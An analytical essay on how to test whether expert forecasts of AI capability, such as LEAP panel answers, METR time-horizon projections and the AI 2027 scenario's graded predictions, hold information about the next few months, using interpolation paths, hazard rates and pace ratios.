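# Testing whether expert forecasts of AI capability are genuinely short-range

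## What is being tested, and on which forecasts

A long-range forecast of AI capability states how well AI systems will do at some task on a date years away. It may also carry information about the next few months, and there are ways to test this before that date. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives an example that shows the difficulty. Todd, who writes about AI and had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. The panel's organisers had given 19% as the best score so far. Someone might ask in 2026 whether that forecast can already be checked.

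Todd's forecast is for the end of 2030, so a score from 2026 doesn't strictly test it. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, which rules out a slow, even climb from 19% to 97%, but the forecast didn't specify a path and is just as compatible with a rapid rise followed by four flat years. Todd also gave a figure for a nearer date, which anyone can check directly, but many long-range forecasts come without one. Testing a 2030 figure in 2026 requires an assumption about the course of progress in between, and if the test fails, the assumption may be wrong rather than the forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers who extrapolate long-range answers from earlier surveys back to nearer dates have to assume a mathematical form, which generally leaves no room for jumps.

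### The numbers in a forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that results from different AI systems are comparable. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The research group Epoch AI developed it and reports the scores. The best score is the highest that any system has reached by a given day, so it cannot fall. It rises only when someone tests a better system, so it can stay the same for weeks and then jump. The score refers to the April 2025 version of the benchmark, and if Epoch AI changes the problems, LEAP's organisers plan to pay for a run on that version.

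The target date is the date a forecast is for. The baseline score is the best score at the time of the forecast, and the forecast gain is the forecast score minus the baseline score. Todd's forecast gain is 97 − 19 = 78 percentage points if we use the organisers' figure as the baseline. A window is some part of the period, such as the first six months, and the realised gain is the measured rise in the best score over that window.

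"Median forecast" can mean one person's median or the whole panel's. On questions like the FrontierMath one, LEAP's organisers ask each person for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The 50th is that person's median, the score they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The organisers then report the median of everyone's medians, which is what Murphy and colleagues mean when they write that the median expert expects 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. The experts disagreed a good deal (23% gave a median of about 90% or more), which this single figure doesn't show. The person in the middle on one question also may not be in the middle on the next, so a comparison of the panel's medians for several benchmarks may not match any expert's view of which benchmark will move most.

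METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers estimate how long software tasks take skilled people, run AI systems on the same tasks, and fit a curve of success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 80% is the system's 80% time horizon. A three-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, not that the system itself works for three hours.

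LEAP's panellists have forecast this measure for a near date and a far one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of that year and eight hours in 2030. Each increase is about 1.2 doublings, but the first would take about eight months and the second three to four years. A reader who had only the 2030 figure and assumed steady growth up to it would therefore have misjudged what the panel expected for 2026. Some of the mismatch may come from the wording, since panellists were asked what the horizon would be at the end of 2026, but when it would reach eight hours.

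### What counts as short-range

A set of forecasts is genuinely short-range if the tasks forecast to improve more also improve more during the first months. Suppose a panel expects scores to rise over five years by 60 points on benchmark A and 20 points on benchmark B. If A's score rises more than B's in the first six months, and the same pattern holds across many such pairs, then the five-year forecasts contained information about the first six months.

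The definition concerns only differences in progress between benchmarks. A panel could meet it despite underestimating progress on every benchmark, provided it knew where progress would be greater, and could fail it even if it got the average pace exactly right. The definition doesn't apply to a single forecast, like Todd's for FrontierMath, because there is nothing to compare it with.

The usual way to express such a relation in one number is a regression slope. Write $G_i$ for the forecast gain on task $i$ over the whole period and $R_i$ for the realised gain on that task in the chosen window. One then fits a straight line through the points:

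$$R_i = a + b\,G_i + e_i$$

The intercept $a$ accounts for progress common to all tasks, and $e_i$ is the residual for task $i$. The slope $b$ is the number of extra points of realised gain associated with each extra point of forecast gain. It is called the window slope when measured over part of the period and the full-period slope when measured over all of it. Six months is a tenth of five years, so if progress is even, only a tenth of each forecast difference should have appeared by then, and a perfect forecast would give a window slope of about 0.1 rather than 1. A slope of zero would mean that the forecasts did not help predict which tasks improved first.

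Here are three ways progress on A and B might turn out, using invented numbers. With only two tasks, the slope is the difference in realised gains divided by the 40-point difference in forecast gains.

| Course of progress | First six months (A, B) | Remaining 4½ years (A, B) | Window slope, first six months | Full-period slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, as forecast | +6, +2 | +54, +18 | 0.1 | 1 |
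| Forecast right only at the end | +3, +3 | +57, +17 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast right at first, extrapolation afterwards | +6, +2 | +30, +30 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A forecast that is right only at the end of its period is good but not short-range. This could happen if experts understand what makes some kinds of task easier for AI than others in the long run, but cannot predict which company will release what in the next few months.

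The bottom row describes experts who know the present well. They have seen the recent trend and perhaps heard about systems close to release, and they assume the same rate of progress until the target date because they have to give a number. Their forecasts predict the first months, but after that the differences they forecast between tasks are unrelated to what happens.

Nobody can distinguish this pattern from even progress during the first six months, because the gains and slopes are identical. I'd therefore define "genuinely short-range" narrowly, as a property of only the near part of a forecast. Whether the far part holds any information is a separate question that requires data from later windows.

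### Why planners cannot wait for the target date

Research on forecasting has mostly dealt with short periods because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts it, scientists don't want to wait fifty years for their results. People who plan by AI forecasts have even less time to wait. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that the uncertainty in these forecasts may not resolve before governments have to make consequential decisions. They also list the shortage of resolved forecasts by which to judge forecasters as one of the field's main weaknesses.

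They advise fixing triggers in advance, which are observable events that would make a government reassess its plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Anyone who revises a plan this way relies on some view of how early progress relates to the long-range forecast. For example, an official who has prepared for the panel's 2030 numbers might see no unusual progress for half a year on the tasks that were supposed to move fast. That is evidence against the forecasts if they are genuinely short-range. But if the forecasts are the kind that become accurate only at the end, the slow start is no evidence at all, and dropping the plan would be a mistake. The official could also make the opposite mistake, because a good first half-year gives no reason to trust the 2030 figure if the experts merely extrapolated.

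Murphy and colleagues propose a different way to avoid waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve. LEAP includes questions that resolve within months as well as questions for 2030 and later, so its organisers can find out who is accurate on the near ones and see what those people expect in the long run. This tests the forecasters rather than their long-range forecasts, so it helps only if skill at short range carries over to long range, which the organisers plan to examine.

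### Where the forecasts come from

The Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP since June 2025, asking five or six questions roughly every month. The first three surveys drew 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public. Questions range from benchmark scores to electricity use and jobs. They often cover several dates each, which makes LEAP unusually convenient for comparing the near and far parts of a forecast. For FrontierMath, the dates were 1 January 2026, 2028 and 2031.

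The same institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI and other dangers. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. The main questions were about catastrophes as late as 2100, but the participants also forecast nearer milestones, including some in AI.

The AI 2025 survey had a much shorter horizon. Volunteers forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks and on measures such as company revenue and public concern about AI. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the following year's round, reports 413 forecasters on the leaderboard and defines the group forecast as the median of their medians.

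The size of the gain forecast in this survey also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's o3 model appeared while people were still answering, and it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast was 40%, which is a gain of 38 points from the old baseline, the largest of the four benchmarks that use percentages, but only 16 points from the new one, the smallest of the four. The fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of open-ended machine learning problems and has its own scale, on which the median forecast was 1.1, so its gain can't be compared with the others without some conversion.

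AI Impacts, a research project, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026.

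Most of the capability questions in these surveys are about timing. Respondents are randomly assigned one of two question forms, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the "fixed-years" form, they give the probability that AI will have some ability by certain years, often ten, twenty and fifty years ahead. In the "fixed-probabilities" form, they give the year by which the probability reaches a certain level. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, according to *Katja Grace*, Time's profile of the project's lead researcher. It also asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. These answers have no baseline score and so no forecast gain, but they do rank the tasks, since those with the earliest dates should be the first that AI masters.

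AI 2027 is a scenario that a small team at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) names Daniel Kokotajlo as its lead author. The scenario describes, in dated steps, how AI systems might take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years. Some steps include numbers, such as annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, which makes the near-term part easier to check than a bare date for superhuman AI would be. But these numbers differ from the medians a survey panel gives. Todd points out that the scenario is a modal forecast, the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their mode was earlier than their median. They would therefore have bet on progress somewhat slower than the scenario.

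## What a long-range forecast implies for the next months

A forecast with one target date gives two points, the baseline score and the forecast score. The score it implies for six months from now depends on the rule used to interpolate between them. The interpolated scores form the implied path.

### Three rules for the path

Let $y_0$ be the baseline score, $y_T$ the forecast score at a target date $T$ years away, and $y(t)$ the score on the path after $t$ years. A straight line adds the same number of points every year:

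$$y(t) = y_0 + (y_T - y_0)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

An exponential path multiplies the score by the same factor every year:

$$y(t) = y_0\left(\frac{y_T}{y_0}\right)^{t/T}$$

This suits quantities without an upper limit, such as METR's time horizon. Percentages stop at 100, and an exponential path doesn't: a score that starts at 19% and doubles yearly would stand at 152% after three years. A logistic path is S-shaped instead, slow near 0% and near 100% and fastest at 50%. Its formula uses the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. With the score $p$ written as a fraction,

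$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and on a logistic path the logit rises in a straight line:

$$\operatorname{logit} y(t) = \operatorname{logit} y_0 + \left(\operatorname{logit} y_T - \operatorname{logit} y_0\right)\frac{t}{T}$$

To turn a logit $x$ back into a score, compute $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

The LEAP experts' median forecast is that the FrontierMath score will rise from 19% to 75% by 2030, a period rounded here to five years. The logits of those scores are −1.45 and 1.10, a distance of 2.55. Six months is a tenth of the period and covers a tenth of the distance, which brings the logit to about −1.20 and the score to 23.2%. The table applies all three rules to this forecast, to Todd's 97%, and to an invented forecast that starts from 2%.

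| Five-year forecast | Straight line after six months | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 75% | 9.3% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 19% to 75% | 24.6% | 21.8% | 23.2% |
| 19% to 97% | 26.8% | 22.4% | 27.7% |

The choice matters most when the baseline is low. Suppose the best score in the top row has reached 5% after six months. That is well below the straight line but well above both curves, so the forecast would appear to predict too much progress if we used the line and too little if we used either curve.

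In the bottom row, the logistic path starts faster than the straight line because the logit scale stretches near 100%, which puts 97% far from the starting value. If Todd had written 99%, the logistic figure for six months would rise from 27.7% to 30.0%, while the straight-line figure would rise by only 0.2 points. Forecasters probably don't mean much by the difference between 97% and 99%, so logistic interpolation is fragile for forecasts this high. It fails for a forecast of exactly 100%, whose logit is infinite.

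### Equal steps on the logit scale

Todd partly blames a misjudgement of low scores for the forecasts from early 2025 that proved too slow. In Todd's view, a benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% shows as much progress as one that rises from 10% to 20%, and far more than one that rises from 10% to 12%. On the logit scale, the first two gains are close, at 0.71 and 0.81, while the third is only 0.20. On a plain logarithmic scale, the first two are exactly equal, at 0.69. The logit scale is also symmetric, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts for as much as one from 10% to 20%.

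There is a reason to expect scores to behave like this, and it comes from the way METR defines its measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, model an AI system's chance $p$ of completing a task as

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a skilled person, $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Every doubling of $h$ therefore adds the same amount, $\beta \ln 2$, to the logit on every task. They found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86, so one doubling adds about 0.6 logits, which would lift success on a task from 10% to 17%, or from 50% to 64%. If the horizon grows exponentially and $\beta$ stays put, scores on tasks of a given length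 follow a logistic path. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks would rise more gradually.

METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an exponential curve fits the time horizons of models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. METR rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve also looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

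Even if a logistic curve fits past progress well, a forecaster may not have had one in mind. Someone who thinks in percentage points, as Todd apparently did in early 2025, may picture a straight line to 2030 even if benchmarks don't move that way. Logistic interpolation would then give a sensible prediction for the next six months that the forecaster never made.

### From a date to a level

Some forecasts name a level and ask for the date. Converting one kind into the other is easy for a record, which never falls. If the longest time horizon reaches eight hours in 2029, it is still at least eight hours at the end of 2030. Conversely, if it is at least eight hours at the end of 2030, it must have reached eight hours by then. With $M(t)$ for the record at date $t$ and $\tau_c$ for the date at which it first reaches a threshold $c$,

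$$P(\tau_c \le t) = P(M(t) \ge c)$$

A person who gives a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by the end of 2030 also gives a 50% chance that the record will be at least eight hours on that date.

Questions about several thresholds at one date give a distribution. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* lists 18 thresholds for the end of that year. Prices imply a 71% chance of passing 16 hours, 53% for 20 hours, 45% for 21 hours and 34% for 24 hours. The median is therefore between 20 and 21 hours, and the chance of a final record between 16 and 24 hours is 71 − 34 = 37%.

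The conversion fails if the measure changes. LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, changes its question sets, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that later scores may be lower than earlier ones. The institute treats the best score so far as a floor for the outcome, so the outcome cannot fall below the record. METR's scale has also changed. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had affected its estimates, and in November it published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Re-estimating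 old models on a new suite can move the record up or down without any new AI system, so a question about thresholds needs to specify which version counts.

### From a deadline to a yearly rate

Forecasts about events often consist of a single probability and a deadline. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. When the rate $\lambda$ is the same every year, the chance of still waiting after $n$ years is $(1-\lambda)^n$. A probability $P$ by the deadline therefore implies

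$$\lambda = 1 - (1-P)^{1/n}$$

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Panellists answered in August and September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), about fifteen years before the deadline. At a constant yearly rate, that forecast implies a 5.9% chance per year, or 3% for the first six months. Dividing 60% by fifteen gives 4% a year, which is too low because each later year's chance applies only if AI has not already succeeded. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%, implying yearly rates above 10.5% and below 2.4%.

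In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, part of the progress in mathematics that, according to Todd, almost nobody had predicted. Assuming a constant rate, the median expert's forecast implied about a 6% chance of a solution within that year. One event can't show whether the 60% was too low, the experts expected a higher rate early on, or something unlikely happened.

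Estimating a near-term probability from a single long-range forecast requires an assumption, whether that is a constant annual rate or a straight line. In LEAP's fourth survey, held in November and December 2025, panellists forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of 10 billion dollars or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert probability of 5% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032. A constant rate based on the 2032 forecast alone would be 9.4% a year, which would put the probability by the end of 2027 at 18%, more than three times the experts' median. The two forecasts together imply a rate of about 2.5% a year through 2027 and 12% a year from 2028 to 2032.

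Conditional forecasts also need adjusting. In LEAP's eighth survey (Wave 8), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly meaning affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The headline median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, but the Forecasting Research Institute had asked for these years on the condition that this happens before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds year is nearer 2057. These figures are approximate, since the panel's medians for two questions need not multiply exactly. The hazard rate would be about 1.6% a year until 2039, or 0.8% for the first six months, so half a year without AGI is almost no evidence about this forecast.

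### LEAP's time-horizon forecasts

Wave 8 also contains the panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, which the previous section introduced. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the doubling time is the most convenient summary. If the horizon goes from $y_0$ to $y_t$ in $t$ months, the doubling time is

$$d = \frac{t}{\log_2(y_t/y_0)}$$

The Manifold market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* shows bettors the doubling times implied by different 50% horizons. Starting from 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, it equates a horizon of six hours a year later with a doubling time of nine months, eight hours with seven months, and twelve hours with 5.3 months.

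Experts expected a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, 8.4 months after the survey opened on 20 April. That is 1.18 doublings, or one every 7.1 months. Reaching eight hours by "2030" takes another 1.23 doublings, over 36 months if "2030" means the start of that year or 48 if it means the end, so each doubling takes 29 to 39 months. The table repeats the calculation for the other groups.

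| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Doubling time until then | Median year for eight hours | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 85–93 months |

The groups almost agree about 2026, but their forecasts for later years differ enormously. Their near-term figures are all close to the historical trend reported by Kwa and colleagues, who found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days (6.7 months) between 2019 and 2025. Perhaps many panellists extended the trend to the end of the year and then expected it to break. If the experts had kept to their own early pace, they would have forecast an eight-hour horizon in about September 2027.

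An exponential path from 1.5 hours to the 2030 answer reaches only about two hours at the end of 2026. There is good historical support for using an exponential, but these experts' answers don't lie on one.

Within three weeks, a new result passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, just short of the other two medians. This doesn't show that capability doubled in 18 days, because the baseline of 1.5 hours was the best published result, and METR acknowledges that the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it can be long. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version in March, before the survey opened, and Todd dates the three-hour mark to April.

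To work out what panellists expected, 1.5 hours is still the right starting point because they saw that figure. Starting from 3.1 hours would mean that the experts forecast almost no progress in 2026, with a doubling time of 63 months, which probably hardly any of them intended. But if a later test attributes the whole rise to the months after the survey, it judges the forecast partly on progress made before the survey. Measurement error, which is large for the newest models, is a further problem.

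### Why the answers need not form one path

The calculation above combines answers to two questions, one about a level and one about a date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the date question was about 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours "or more". An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks of exactly eight hours, and success is lower on longer ones. Panellists who took "or more" literally were therefore forecasting a harder milestone and would have named a later year. This could explain some of the apparent slowdown after 2026.

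People may also think differently when asked for a date than when asked for a level. The two questions are equivalent for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, but people who answer a survey in under an hour don't necessarily check one answer against the other.

Taking medians across people creates a separate problem, which would remain even if every panellist were perfectly consistent. Here are three invented panellists, with each year counted to its end:

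| Panellist | Horizon at end of 2026 | Year for eight hours | Doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 hours | 2028 | 14 months |
| B | 3.4 hours | 2034 | 78 months |
| C | 5 hours | 2030 | 71 months |

The median level is B's 3.4 hours and the median year is C's 2030, the same pair as in the real survey. Joining them gives a doubling time of 39 months, which none of the three expects. The median of their own doubling times is 71 months. The remedy is to work out each person's path first and summarise the paths afterwards, which requires the individual answers. (Even one person's medians for successive dates don't have to add up when progress comes in jumps.)

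Wave 8's experts may therefore be less committed to a sharp slowdown than the table suggests. Still, the gap between 7 and 29 months is wide, and the superforecasters' answers also imply a slowdown, though a much smaller one if they meant early 2028.

### What a nearer date adds

People often test long-range forecasts informally against early results. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* reviews forecasts made on 14 January 2026 for the end of that year. About a month later, their author already found the ones for software engineering "much too conservative". That judgement requires some view of how much of the year's progress should have come by February.

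Without an assumed path, a forecast for a single date can be proved wrong early only if the record, which never falls, passes the forecast level ahead of time. The LEAP experts' median forecast for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. By September 2026, the best FrontierMath score had also passed the experts' 2030 median. These cases require no assumed path because the final figure can't be lower than what AI has already achieved. Slow progress can't prove a forecast wrong early, since the record could still catch up later. A collection of forecasts settled ahead of time will therefore contain only underestimates, however good the forecasters are.

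Every other early test depends on the assumed shape of the path to the forecast, but the shape matters less when the forecast date is nearer. Using only the experts' forecast of eight hours at the end of 2030, the 80% horizon should have grown by 0.3 hours in the first six months on an exponential path and by 0.7 hours on a straight line. Adding their forecast for the end of 2026 raises these figures to 1.2 and 1.4 hours, so the choice of path makes little difference. A scenario with many dated steps, such as AI 2027, leaves even less to assume, but the tester still has to choose a path between steps.

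## Comparing the realised pace with the forecast pace

Once a forecast has an implied path, the simplest test is to divide the progress AI has made by the progress the path predicts for the same period. The result is the pace ratio. A ratio of 1 means AI is progressing as fast as forecast, and 0.5 means half as fast.

### Gains and delays

There are two ways to compute the ratio, and they can give different answers. The level form compares gains, with $M(t)$ again for the record and $y(t)$ for the path:

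$$r_{\text{level}} = \frac{M(t) - y_0}{y(t) - y_0}$$

The time form compares dates instead. One finds the time $s$ at which the path reaches today's measured score, so that $y(s) = M(t)$, and divides it by the time that has passed:

$$r_{\text{time}} = \frac{s}{t}$$

The two forms give the same result when the forecast path is straight, but not when it is curved. In each row of this table, which uses invented numbers, AI takes twelve months to reach the level that the forecast path reaches after six.

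| Path | Start | Path at 6 months | Path at 12 months | Measured at 12 months | Level form | Time form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exponential | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Flattening | 60% | 84% | 90% | 84% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

On an exponential path, most of the predicted gain comes late, so a six-month delay removes more than half of it. When AI is ahead, the level form overstates the lead. A measured horizon of eight hours after twelve months would give 2.33 in level form but 1.5 in time form. The two forms agree if progress is counted in doublings instead of hours. One doubling out of a predicted two, for example, gives 0.5 in both.

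The time form is more useful for planning because it converts directly into a delay, but it is sensitive to small changes in the measured score where the path is nearly flat. In the bottom row, a measured score one point higher would raise the time ratio by about 0.08 and the level ratio by only 0.03. The time form also cannot be calculated once AI has passed the forecast for the target date, because the path ends there.

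### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has applied this test to its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a method in which forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on track or heading in another direction entirely. If events are roughly on track, the forecasters estimate how fast they are moving relative to the scenario and speed up or slow down the forecast to match.

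They graded 15 quantitative predictions for 2025. The predictions covered benchmark scores, METR's time horizon, the leading AI company's revenue and valuation, computing power, and "AI software R&D uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. They gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1x means progress matched the forecast pace and 2x means it was twice as fast.

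The financial predictions show how such a multiplier is calculated. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after the scenario came out. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after about six months, which gives a time ratio between 0.3 and 0.5 depending on the exact days. OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The scenario's next revenue figure was $38 billion for September 2026, and exponential growth between the two predictions would pass $20 billion a little over a month after $18 billion. Revenue was therefore about a month ahead after nine months, a time ratio of roughly 1.1.

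Their aggregate estimates were between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, and they gave roughly 65% as the headline figure. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of those predictions don't have a pace. For instance, in the scenario the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they now think the lead among the top American companies is closer to zero to two months.

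### Which average to take

For the headline figure, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace but counts as only one category in the headline figure.

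An invented example with five categories shows the same pattern. Computing power has seven predictions, all with a ratio of 1, and the other four categories have two predictions each, with ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average over categories is 0.6. The average over predictions is 0.73, because nearly half of them are about computing power. The median prediction is higher, at 0.8, because the slow predictions lower the mean but not the median, which is the eighth of 15 values and falls just below the seven computing power predictions.

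In the real grading, if the seven computing predictions averaged 1, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. So choosing between 65% and 75% mostly means deciding how much weight to give computing power.

Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because most of their uncertainty about timelines concerns how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capability directly. Their reason is sensible, but the category average has its own weakness, since it gives revenue, which companies report, no more weight than uplift, which outsiders have to guess.

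### What a single ratio depends on

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Dividing 74.5 by 85 gives 0.88, which looks like a near miss. But AI had 72% to begin with, and the pace ratio counts only the gain:

$$\frac{74.5 - 72}{85 - 72} = \frac{2.5}{13} \approx 0.19$$

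The shape of the path hardly affects the ratio here, since the same calculation on the logit scale gives 0.16. The baseline matters much more, and a true starting point of 70% would make the ratio 4.5/15, or 0.30. Predicted gains are small over short windows, so an error of a point or two in any of the three scores can change the ratio a lot.

The result also depends on the date of the check. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%. If "mid-2025" means the end of July, four months into the scenario, a straight line from 72% to 85% reaches 81% after about 2.8 months. AI took up to nine months to reach that score, so the time ratio is at least 0.31. That is still slow, but considerably faster than 0.19, even though the forecast is the same.

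The result for METR's 80% time horizon depends heavily on which forecast curve is used. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one curve and 0.66 times the pace of another, though both were supposed to represent AI 2027. The first is a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, chosen from those in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. The second comes from the project's original published graph, which contained an error. If these are time ratios, then after nine months AI had reached a level that the model's curve reaches in 9.4 months and the published curve in 5.9.

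Either curve could count as the forecast. The corrected curve better reflects what the forecasters' model implied, but anyone who planned by the graph in 2025 was using the original. A forecaster who finds an error after the results are in also has an incentive to choose the version that makes the forecast look more accurate, so it matters that Lifland and Kokotajlo published both numbers.

Correcting the graph doesn't establish the forecast pace, because a scenario with a fixed date for automated coding can still have many different time-horizon paths. The central trajectory from the April 2025 model has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours, at 40 hours a week) at the end of 2026. In the project's newer model, a hand-built trajectory at the speed of AI 2027 has a horizon of about a year (2,000 working hours) on the same date. A measured horizon of three weeks at that point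 would be on pace by the older model but far behind by the newer one.

Uplift raises a different problem because the forecasters later revised the baseline. When they wrote AI 2027, METR had not yet published its trial in which software developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo then lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was close to their original estimate for its start. There was therefore almost no progress measured from the old baseline, but a good deal measured from the new one, and the AI Futures Project told a reader that the grading was arguably too harsh for this reason. Both measurements are legitimate, since the old baseline shows how far behind schedule AI is and the new one shows how fast it is moving.

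### The updates of July and August 2026

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading, giving a pace of about 75% from a preliminary analysis of newer data. The rise from 65% implies a larger rise in recent speed, because the ratio covers all progress since April 2025. At 65%, AI made 5.9 months of the scenario's progress in the nine months to the end of 2025, and at 75%, it made 11.3 months of progress in the fifteen months to July 2026. If both figures cover the same metrics, AI made 5.4 months of scenario progress in the last six months, a pace of 90%.

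That condition may not hold, and it doesn't for the next update. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of metrics and the method of averaging. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and graded uplift from public and internal AI systems separately. Removing a result as slow as SWE-bench raises the average even if nothing else changes, so part of the rise since February may come from the new selection of metrics.

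The same update shows that events are hard to grade this way. The scenario's section for mid-2026 has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects, which had apparently not happened by mid-August. Until an event happens, the ratio can only be given an upper limit. Here the limit is the forecast time of about 15 months divided by the 16.5 months that had passed, or 0.9, and it keeps falling until the event occurs.

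### From a pace to a new end date

To turn a pace ratio $r$ into a new date, divide the time between the start of the scenario and the predicted event by $r$:

$$\text{new date} = \text{start} + \frac{\text{predicted date} - \text{start}}{r}$$

AI 2027 describes a "takeoff" from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the forecast pace, it would happen 32 to 51 months after April 2025, which matches the range from late 2027 to mid-2029 that Lifland and Kokotajlo give. The table repeats the calculation for the other averages from February.

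| Average | Pace ratio | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over categories | 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the end of the takeoff by eleven months.

The calculation assumes that the ratio of realised to forecast pace stays constant. Under this assumption, progress still speeds up as AI takes over research, as it does in the scenario, but the acceleration is spread over a longer period. This requires everything that drives progress to stretch by the same factor. But computing power and research staff grow on a separate schedule, so a takeoff that starts a year late may begin after their growth has slowed.

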